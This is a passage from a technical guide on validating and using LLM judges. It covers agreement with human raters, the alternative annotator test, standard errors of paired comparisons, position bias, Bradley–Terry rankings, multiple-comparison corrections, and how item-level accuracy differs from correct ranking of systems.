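A typical judge in the study by Norman and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.48, agrees with a person on MT-Bench about as well as another person would. Two human raters agreed on 63% of pairs with ties included, which by the same arithmetic is a kappa of about 0.45. Comparing the judge's kappa with a fixed threshold would not have shown this. The useful baseline is how well humans agree with one another on the same answers, under the same rubric and by the same coefficient.

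The judge's agreement with raters and the raters' agreement with each other have to be measured the same way to be comparable. A common mistake is to measure the judge against the raters' majority vote but the raters against each other individually. A majority vote contains fewer random errors than an individual rating, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose three raters and a judge each mark answers correctly 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Two raters agree with each other 82% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority vote almost 88% of the time, so it appears almost six points better than a rater even though it is equally accurate.

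Han and colleagues avoid this in the second of their two steps. In the first, they required each judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three raters' scores, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. In the second, they computed each judge's kappa with each rater, averaged the three results and compared that average with the kappas between raters, which averaged 0.801. Twenty-seven judges passed both steps. The nine that passed only the first had put the answers in roughly the right order but hadn't matched the raters' actual scores closely enough.

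Han and colleagues then divide the 27 into 4 "super-consistent" judges, whose kappa is more than one standard deviation above the human average, and 23 "human-like" ones. The three raters form only three pairs, so that standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Bagel-34B counts as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a slightly higher 0.806. The division is too unreliable to guide a choice between judges, though the overall finding that half the judges came close to human agreement is more reliable.

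These judges had a reference answer to check against, which makes grading easier. Results were much more uneven across the wider range of tasks in JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) used it to test 11 models on 20 data sets with human ratings. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28, but it was 0.84 on one set of instruction-following comparisons and −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety.

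Where several people had rated each item, Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated an upper bound, which is how well a single rater agrees with the combined ratings. On a test of whether summaries were factually consistent, GPT-4o reached 0.72 against a bound of 0.74. On one set of yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies, it reached 0.05 against a bound of 0.58. The second task was clearly possible for people, so its difficulty can't be the whole explanation. (The bound slightly flatters the humans, since each rater's own score is part of the combined rating.)

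Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so we can infer little about current judges from these figures, but newer studies still find variation between tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that the judges matched people better on text written by humans than on text written by models. This is a drawback because judges are mostly used to grade text written by models.

### The alternative annotator test

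Comparing two averages by eye leaves open how close is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least two raters, and preferably three or more. With three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, it works like this:

1. Leave out Ana, and use Ben's and Carla's labels as the standard.
2. On each answer, see whether the judge or Ana is closer to that standard. For categories such as pass and fail, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For numeric scores, it depends on the distance from their scores. A tie counts as a success for both.
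3. Work out the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the judge. Subtract an allowance from Ana's share, because she costs more. If the judge's share is still higher by a statistically significant margin, the judge beats Ana.
4. Repeat the process for Ben and for Carla, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters, which here means two of the three.

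The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that on 100 answers the judge and Ana tie 70 times, the judge is closer 12 times and Ana is closer 18 times. The judge's share is 0.82 and Ana's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's share must be significantly above 0.68, and it is (p is about 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it must be significantly above 0.78, and it is not. So on the same data, the judge would beat Ana if she were an expert but not if she were a crowdworker.

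A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as the rater. The choice of allowance can also decide whether a judge passes. In the paper's experiments, almost every model passed on almost every data set once the allowance exceeded 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should choose and justify the allowance before they see the judge's results.

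The paper tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. On every data set except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. On SummEval, no model passed with a plain prompt, but two did when the prompt included four labelled examples. Success also varied within a data set. When the task was to describe skin lesions from photographs, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

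The best judge usually needed fewer than 100 answers to pass with an allowance of 0.2, and generally 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. A good judge is more likely to pass with a larger sample, so a failure on 40 answers may only mean that the sample was too small.

Like percent agreement, the test can mislead when one label is very common. SummEval's raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B gave top scores about as often and passed the test for that quality, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time and did far worse. Yet across SummEval as a whole, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the raters'. A judge that gives nearly every summary a 5 will often match such raters but barely distinguishes good summaries from bad ones. The paper proposes giving rarer labels more weight when one label dominates, and recommends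 testing each quality separately.

The method also assumes that the answers are a random sample and that the raters are competent. A judge can outperform weak raters without being good. The paper recommends reporting how well the raters agreed with each other, so readers can notice when the raters were weak.

*AltRA-Test*, the 2026 successor, replaces one human label on each answer with the judge's and measures how much disagreement within the group rises. By default, the judge passes if the rise is no more than 10%. Of 201 combinations of a newer judge and a data set, 71 passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. No judge passed on a data set about loneliness, where the human raters agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90.

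One data set of images had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked directly. Human raters were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but sorting images into ten everyday categories is very different from judging whether a customer-service reply is good. In simulations, a judge giving random labels could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

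### How precise the coefficient is

All of these coefficients are estimates, and a modest sample can leave them quite uncertain. Suppose the company labels 200 random answers, finds 146 good and 54 bad, and gets the same error rates as in the full set. The approximate 95% ranges would be:

| | Estimate | Range with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84.3% | 79% to 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
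| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.81 |
| Youden's J | 0.59 | 0.46 to 0.72 |

Specificity is much less certain than sensitivity because it is estimated from only 54 answers, and this accounts for most of the uncertainty in J. When bad answers are rare, a sample of 200 labeled answers may include only a few of them. The range for kappa comes from a common approximation, which divides the standard error of percent agreement by one minus the chance agreement.

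A bootstrap can give a 95% confidence interval for any of these coefficients. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled answers, allowing repeats, recalculates the coefficient, and does this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If the sample includes two answers to the same question, the researcher should again draw whole questions rather than individual answers.

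Buying more labels would narrow the range. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to choose a better set of answers to label. The judge and several other LLMs first score every answer, which is cheap, and the method measures how well the judge agrees with the other models overall. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows. Human raters label only the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure. The idea is that a subset that is typical in this respect will probably also be typical of the judge's agreement with humans.

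Across 15 data sets, this reduced the average error in the estimate by 18.7% compared with a random subset, equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels. Unell and colleagues put the saving at $1,041.67 on one set of medical texts. The improvement was smaller when the aim was only to decide whether a judge was above a required threshold.

The method depends on other LLMs disagreeing with the judge on roughly the same items as people would. If all the models make the same errors, the chosen subset may look typical without being so. Unell and colleagues tested the method on correlations and two other reliability measures for scores, but not on Cohen's kappa or J. Unlike a random sample, the chosen subset doesn't guarantee an estimate that is right on average. A company that wants to use the same labels later to correct a comparison would do better to choose the items at random.

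### Choosing the best of several judges

Researchers often try many judges or prompts on the same labels and report the highest agreement they find. That figure will usually be too high, because the top score depends partly on luck as well as on the quality of the judge. Suppose 20 judges would each agree with the raters 80% of the time in the long run. On a sample of 100 answers, each would typically score within about four points of 80%. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. With 500 answers, it would score about 83%.

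Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the exaggeration is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. None of the 20 judges in this example is actually better than the others.

The same caution applies to some published results. In *AltRA-Test*, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 out of 201 when each judge could use whichever of up to five prompts worked best. Better prompts probably account for some of the 24 extra passes, but luck may account for others, because each judge had several chances to pass on the same labels.

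The company's split between development questions and the rest also guards against this, provided that it chooses a judge using the development questions and tests only that judge on the rest. The same applies to the score at which an answer counts as a pass, which Collot and colleagues advise tuning on separate data.

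## Comparing models or prompts with a fixed judge

Once the company has validated its judge, it can use the judge to compare prompts A and B. In this experiment, the company changes only the prompt and attributes any difference in scores to that change. Suppose the company developed the prompts and the judge on other questions, so it can use all 500 here. The judge passes 375 of the answers written with prompt A (75.0%) and 366 written with prompt B (73.2%).

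### What to freeze

| What to freeze | How to do it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Give every system the same questions | One system gets easier questions |
| Judge version | Use a dated version of the model | The provider updates the model halfway through |
| Judge prompt and rubric | Save the exact text before scoring starts | Later answers face a different standard |
| Scale | Keep the same range and pass mark | The same score means different things for different systems |
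| Answer order | Show every pair in both orders | An answer gains from its position |
| Sampling settings | Keep the temperature (how random the output is), reasoning effort and length limits the same | One system has more room to answer than another |

The layout of the judge's prompt can affect its accuracy. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the tool calls of AI agents, replaced a structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction, and one judge's agreement with the known correct labels fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and a different model's answers, the effect changed in size and, on hard queries, in direction. A researcher who changes the judge's prompt halfway through a comparison therefore has to score everything again, because no standard adjustment would correct the earlier scores.

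Switching to a new version of the judge can also change how models rank. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, judge the same ten models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. The two judges ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A company that expects to add systems to its comparison later should save every answer, because it may have to score them all again with a new judge.

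The rule for handling unreadable verdicts must also stay the same throughout the comparison. If a judge gives more unreadable verdicts on one system's answers, dropping those questions can distort the comparison. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses contained no usable verdict, mostly because they ran past the length limit. Requiring a structured output format almost eliminated the problem. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of the answers and the judge's output, along with the model version, provider and settings.

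### Changing the model and the prompt together

Suppose the company also has a newer model and tries it with both prompts. The judge's pass rates, ignoring sampling error for the moment, are:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Newer model | 74.0% | 79.0% |

If the company had tested only the current model with prompt A and the newer model with prompt B, it would have seen a 4-point rise and been unable to tell what caused it. The full table shows that neither change helps alone. Prompt B lowers the current model's score, and the newer model does slightly worse than the current one with prompt A. The effect of the prompt depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

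Testing all four combinations takes twice as much work as testing two. The company could skip the extra tests if it only had to choose between two model-and-prompt packages, but it should then attribute any improvement to the whole package, not to the model or the prompt alone.

### When a shared prompt is unfair

How well a prompt works often depends on the model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which a prompt optimised for one model was not the best for another, and the best templates didn't carry over even within one family of models. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore favour the model it was developed on. If the company spent six months refining prompt A on its current model, testing the newer model with prompt A shows how well it performs with a prompt written for its predecessor.

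*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) replaced a single fixed prompt with several structured ones, and the ranking of models changed on five of seven benchmarks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimising the prompts changed the rankings significantly, but it didn't repeat the optimisation, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

Tuning the prompt for only one model also makes the comparison unfair. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their default prompts changed the rankings.

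To find out what would happen if it swapped the model and changed nothing else in its product, the company should use the same prompt for every model. If it wants to know what each model can do, NAAIMES advises adapting the prompts to the models. The company should then spend similar effort on each model's prompt, tune the prompts on questions that it leaves out of the final comparison, and record what it tried.

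### The standard error of a paired difference

A lead of 1.8 points could be due to chance in which 500 questions the company used. Language model papers used to ignore this possibility and print the highest score in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the standard statistics of experiments to the problem, and much of the later work builds on that paper. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary from one draw to another.

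Both prompts answered the same questions, so the company can compare them question by question. Suppose the judge passes both answers on 300 questions:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 300 | 75 | 375 |
| A fails | 66 | 59 | 125 |
| Total | 366 | 134 | 500 |

The difference is +1 on the 75 questions where only A passes, −1 on the 66 where only B passes, and 0 on the other 359. The average is 9/500, or 1.8 points. Its standard error is

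standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

The variance of the differences is about 0.282, so the standard error is √(0.282 / 500), or about 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −2.9 to +6.5 points. The company can't tell from this interval which prompt the judge would favour on a larger set of questions.

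If the company ignored the pairing, it would add the variances of the two pass rates and get a standard error of 2.8 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because some questions are hard with either prompt, and their difficulty cancels out when the company subtracts one score from the other. Pairing is almost always worth using because it needs no extra data.

The same arithmetic shows how many questions a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level,

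number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gap²

With 500 questions, the company could reliably detect a gap of about 6.7 points. Detecting one of 1.8 points would take about 6,800 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a gap of 3 points. (The assumptions in that example actually give a variance of 1/12 instead of the 1/9 that Miller uses, so about 730 would be enough.)

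Setting questions aside for tuning leaves fewer for the comparison, which needs many. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If the company kept only 125 of its 500 questions for the comparison, its standard error would double to 4.7 points.

### Questions that come in groups

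The calculation assumes that the company drew each question separately. Suppose instead that the 500 questions came from 100 customers who asked five each. If prompt A handles one customer's unusual account better, it may do better on all five of that customer's questions, so they provide less information than five questions from different customers.

A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the differences within each group and measuring how much the totals vary between groups. If the differences for any two questions from the same customer had a correlation of 0.2, the company's standard error would rise from 2.4 to 3.2 points.

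The correction can be much larger. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for one model's average score. In a comparison of two models, some of the shared difficulty of a passage may cancel out.

### Repeated answers and repeated verdicts

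A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and a judge may score the same answer differently. Averaging scores over repeated answers or repeated verdicts reduces this noise, but one kind of repetition is much more useful than the other.

In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Collecting more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

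*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, in paired comparisons on many real tests, variation in a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing the models' results by question or averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. A program can check the answers to these problems, so the figures include no noise from a judge.

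The company should average the scores for each question before it calculates the standard error. Treating four answers to each of 500 questions as 2,000 separate questions would make the result look more precise than it is. Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature just to reduce the noise, because the model may behave differently at the new setting. The company should test its prompts at the temperature it will use for customers.

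Lowering the judge's temperature is easier to justify, since the judge is only a measuring tool, but it doesn't make the verdicts fully repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.2%. With Gemini, the noise averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and the same models made up the top one, three and five in all ten runs. With the Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five sometimes changed from run to run. All the judges ran on Google's cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

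Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times. If the company's judge changed 5% of its verdicts between runs, five runs would lower the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.2 points, about as much as adding 80 questions would. It would make more sense to repeat the judging on a small sample first, then pay for full repeats only if the verdicts changed much more often than that.

### Answer order and ties

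In pairwise comparisons, position bias can decide the winner. Suppose a judge compares answers from prompts A and B on 100 questions. It prefers A's answer on 30 and B's on 30, regardless of order. On the other 40, it finds the answers about equally good and always picks the first. If A always comes first, A wins 70% of the comparisons. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the 40 close questions split evenly and each prompt wins 50%.

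The usual scoring gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The company can average the scores from the two orders, so a question scores 0.5 if the judge reverses its choice. A stricter rule counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders and calls everything else a tie. The rules differ when an answer wins in one order and ties in the other, so the company should choose one before it sees the results. Either way, the two verdicts on a question produce one score and count as one item.

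In Ayyagari's main experiment, each model's answer always came second, after an answer from a fixed reference model. This treats all the models alike, but a judge that prefers the first answer would underrate all of them, probably most of all those close to the reference in quality. A pilot found the same winner in both orders. However, it compared a model with a cheaper and weaker version of itself, so it provides little evidence about models of similar quality.

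### Bradley–Terry strengths for many systems

When all the systems answer the same questions and the judge scores each answer separately, the average scores already give a ranking. Pairwise verdicts are harder to combine, especially when some pairs of systems have never met. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength, such that

chance that X beats Y = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y)

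Software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely, usually counting a tie as half a win. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. A's strength is then 1.5 times B's, and B's is about 2.33 times C's, so A's is 3.5 times C's. The fitted model predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, even if the judge never compared them.

Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side. A 60% win rate corresponds to a difference of about 70 points. A researcher can get error bars by resampling whole questions and re-estimating the strengths each time.

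The model assumes that one number can describe each system. If A actually beat C only 55% of the time, perhaps because C is unusually good at the questions A finds hard, no set of strengths could fit all three results. Wang also points out that two versions of the same model may give very similar answers, so a direct comparison between them has little noise. A rating that also includes their results against very different models loses this advantage. A company choosing between two prompts should therefore use the paired difference and keep Bradley–Terry for leaderboards.

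### Testing many pairs at once

Comparing more systems makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the six pairs needs a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. In the simulation, this reduced the false alarms to about 4%. Holm's method is slightly less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

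Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 differences were significant without a correction, and three remained significant with either method. One of those three was borderline, because a different but equally reasonable analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, applies it to all pairs automatically. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences reported as significant. This less strict method suits a first screening, because the company will test the promising prompts again.

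### Choosing among eight prompts

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces the evalstats software package, shows how badly a small comparison can go. A small language model sorted 120 customer support tickets into categories with each of eight prompts, which ranged from a bare instruction to ones with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The experiment scored the model against labels written by hand, so the scores contain no judge error.

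The experiment treated the results on all 120 tickets as the truth and drew 20 tickets at random 5,000 times, to simulate a developer who had only those 20. In 43% of draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was worse than the best prompt on all 120. This includes prompts that were nearly as good as the best, so the developer may often have lost little. Looking for gaps between the error bars didn't help, because gaps appeared in only 0.1% of draws.

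Bootstrap intervals were too narrow, so they seemed to find more differences. A 95% interval for the difference between two prompts should contain the true difference 95% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained it 88% of the time, and intervals from a more elaborate version called BCa contained it 82% of the time.

For example, if two prompts give the same result on all 20 tickets, every resample will also show no difference, and the interval will have zero width. But two prompts whose results differ on 5% of all tickets would still match on a random 20 more than a third of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) similarly argues that ordinary standard errors are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. The company's 500 questions are probably enough for either resampling or standard errors.

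Eight prompts make 28 pairs, so the intervals in the experiment were also widened with a Šidák correction, which is very close to Bonferroni's. At least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals still missed its pair's true difference in about 90% of draws. The evalstats package instead uses the Bonett–Price interval, which is designed for paired pass-or-fail results. With the same correction, at least one of these intervals missed in only 0.6% of draws.

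With 20 tickets, these safer intervals were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97% of draws, along with about two of the other seven prompts, and never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. The results would probably be somewhat worse with 80 new tickets, because each draw of 80 contained up to two-thirds of the 120 tickets that defined the right answer. Several prompts usually remained even with 80 tickets, and a developer could reasonably choose the cheapest or fastest of them.

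### What the difference shows without human labels

The company can report that, on customer questions like these 500 and under this rubric, its judge passed prompt A's answers 1.8 percentage points more often than prompt B's, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +6.5. If all the questions came from one month, the result may not apply to a month with a new product or a billing error.

A different judge might rank the models differently. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions and graded all the answers, including their own. Depending on the judge, three different models had the highest score outright. One judge, a small Qwen model, gave all five models nearly the same score and tied itself for first, although its average score across the five judges was the lowest.

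A larger set of questions would not have resolved this, because the error from choosing one judge stays the same however many answers it grades. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated standard errors that also account for the choice of judge and prompt wording. In tests of safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than these. These figures are for average scores. The two kinds of standard error may differ less when comparing systems, because a judge that is equally harsh on both systems causes no error in the comparison. The ordinary standard error is still right for a claim about this judge, but a claim about LLM judges in general needs the larger one.

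Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating several judges across the questions, which takes no more judge calls than using one. With five judge calls per question, a single judge chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for the rotation. The company could freeze such a rotation as it would a single judge, provided that the same judge graded both prompts' answers to each question. The panel's average would still come from language models, which may share the same biases.

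The judge's slight preference for prompt A may not match people's either. In this example, the human raters found more of B's answers good.

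## Agreement on single answers and correct ranking of systems

The company's judge agrees with the raters on 84.3% of answers but ranks the wrong prompt first. It passes slightly more of prompt A's answers, whereas the raters consider more of prompt B's answers good. The judge is fairly accurate at the item level, on single answers, but wrong at the system level, where its verdicts are averaged for each system and used to rank the systems.

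Machine translation researchers made this distinction before LLM judges existed, testing automatic metrics separately on single sentences and on whole translation systems. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one. It is a poor measure of the quality of a single sentence but is more reliable for comparing two similar systems.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

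Suppose two chatbots, P and Q, each answer 1,000 questions, and raters find 700 of P's answers good and 600 of Q's. A noisy judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of each chatbot's answers. A biased judge passes half of Q's bad answers and makes no other mistakes.

| | Raters | Noisy judge (on average) | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's answers passed | 700 | 580 | 700 |
| Q's answers passed | 600 | 540 | 800 |
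| Agreement with the raters | | 70% | 90% |
| Chatbot ranked first | P | P | Q |

The noisy judge wrongly fails 210 of P's good answers and wrongly passes 90 of its bad ones. For Q, the figures are 180 and 120. These mistakes shrink the gap from 10 points to 4 but don't reverse it. Chance could still put Q ahead on a particular set of 1,000 questions, but only about 3% of the time, and almost never with 10,000 questions. The biased judge makes a third as many mistakes, but they all favour Q, so more questions would only make its wrong ranking more certain.

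### Close pairs and distant pairs

Low agreement can also come from comparisons that hardly affect the ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If one text would beat another 52% of the time, a verdict for the weaker text is almost as likely as one for the stronger, so it is weak evidence about the judge. If the stronger text would win 90% of the time, a verdict for the weaker text is probably a mistake. Reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood about 27 times as much in the second case as in the first.

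They simulated judges that all agreed with humans on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more of those pairs were far apart in quality, the worse the judge's overall ranking was.

Brocai and Becker also had six small models compare 200 school texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, for how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B made the same choice in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their final rankings had nearly the same correlation with the teachers' ranking, 0.68 and 0.69. Across these texts and a second set of student essays, a judge's consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart predicted its ranking accuracy well. Consistency on all pairs predicted accuracy less well, and that relationship was not statistically significant. The study ranked texts instead of AI systems,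 so its figures may not apply to systems, but the reasoning applies to both.

Human raters can also disagree on single answers but rank systems the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored a model's legal reasoning from 1 to 5. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14, but all three put the study's three experimental settings in the same order. Three annotators ranking at random would all choose the same order one time in 36.

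### How well judges rank systems

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested 48 judges on how well they rank systems. The judges scored answers from 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, about 1.5 million scores in all. Eight judges were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. The other 40 were ten LLMs with four prompts each:

- a score from 0 to 100
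- a grade from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
- a comparison with an answer from a fixed GPT-4 model.

Gera and colleagues turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with a ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. They measured the match with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

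The rank correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when half the pairs are in the opposite order. The best judge, a Qwen model that gave verbal grades, reached 0.83, so it ordered about one pair in 12 differently from the voters. The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. Mistral Large was near the top with verbal grades, at 0.81, but at the bottom with yes-or-no probabilities, at 0.37. With those probabilities, it ordered almost a third of pairs differently from the voters.

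The judges that did best on RewardBench, which tests single comparisons, were not always the best at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues note other possible reasons for this, including that the makers of some reward models may have tuned them to do well on RewardBench.

Gera and colleagues also describe two traits that item-level tests don't reveal. The first is decisiveness. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, some judges preferred it more than 90% of the time. They fit a curve to each judge's win rates and summarise its shape in one number, which is 1 if the win rates are as extreme as people's and higher if they are more extreme. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (correlation 0.55). This makes sense because random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so an indecisive judge may just be a noisy one.

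The second trait is bias towards particular systems. For each system, Gera and colleagues calculated the average difference between its win rate with the judge and its win rate with people, after adjusting for the judge's decisiveness. They measured how much this difference varied across systems. Judges with more variation ranked systems worse (correlation −0.56). Part of this correlation arises because both measures compare the judge with the same human votes.

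Many judges shared the same biases. Most overrated the model Athene-70B, often placing it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. However, the voters and the judges saw different questions and answers, because Chatbot Arena had not released the text behind its votes. Some of the apparent bias could therefore come from systems doing better on one set of questions than on the other.

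### Questions, prompts and ways of combining scores

A ranking also depends on the test questions and on how researchers combine the scores. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed these one at a time. They used 12 judges to rank 18 systems and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking.

The correlation between judge and human rankings depended heavily on the questions. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose between pairs of answers, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.49 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, and at 0.84 on the harder Arena-Hard prompts. Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard always gave higher correlations, but their results include exceptions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time and the researchers combined its scores with Bradley–Terry, the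 correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval and 0.72 on Arena-Hard.

How scores were combined mattered most for weaker judges. With the same Llama scores on AlpacaEval, ranking systems by median score gave a correlation of 0.18, ranking by mean score gave 0.56, and converting the scores to wins and losses on each question gave 0.88. Llama gave most answers very similar scores, so the averages barely separated the systems. Small score differences between two answers to the same question were still informative. With GPT-4o, the combining method made little difference. Gera and colleagues found no significant effect of the method across their judges.

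Asking a judge how much better one answer was, on a five-point scale, usually worked worse than asking only which was better. This may help explain why Gera and colleagues got relatively poor rankings from most judges with their comparison prompt, which also offered five options. If the number of pairwise comparisons is limited, Gao and colleagues recommend using more questions rather than comparing more pairs of systems on each question.

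They also ranked the judges twice on the same human-labelled comparisons, once by accuracy on single comparisons and once by how well each judge's combined verdicts reproduced the human ranking of systems. The two rankings differed substantially, so a team that picks a judge from an item-level leaderboard may miss the best one for comparing systems.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on judges of search results, warns that a judge's system rankings can closely match those of human raters even when the two disagree on individual labels. Such a judge might rank today's systems correctly but misjudge a future system that gives a different kind of answer. *DV-World* (2026), a test of AI agents that make charts, reports agreement on single rubric items, on whole tasks and on the ranking of models.

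### Systems that are close in ability

Most of these rankings include systems of very different ability, which are easy to put in order, but developers more often compare two versions of the same model. In *The Progress Illusion* (2025), Xu, Gaur and colleagues checked eight popular automatic evaluations against Chatbot Arena, first on all pairs of models and then only on pairs with similar scores. They defined "similar" by the size of improvement that recent papers typically reported, which was 2 points on most benchmarks and 0.5 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

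| Benchmark | Kendall's tau, all pairs | Kendall's tau, similar scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |

A tau of 0.87 means the benchmark's ranking matches the voters' ranking on about 93% of pairs of systems. At 0.20, the rankings match on about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. For pairs less than 0.3 points apart on MT-Bench, tau was 0.22. The three versions of Vicuna-7B in the original MT-Bench paper were less than 0.1 points apart.

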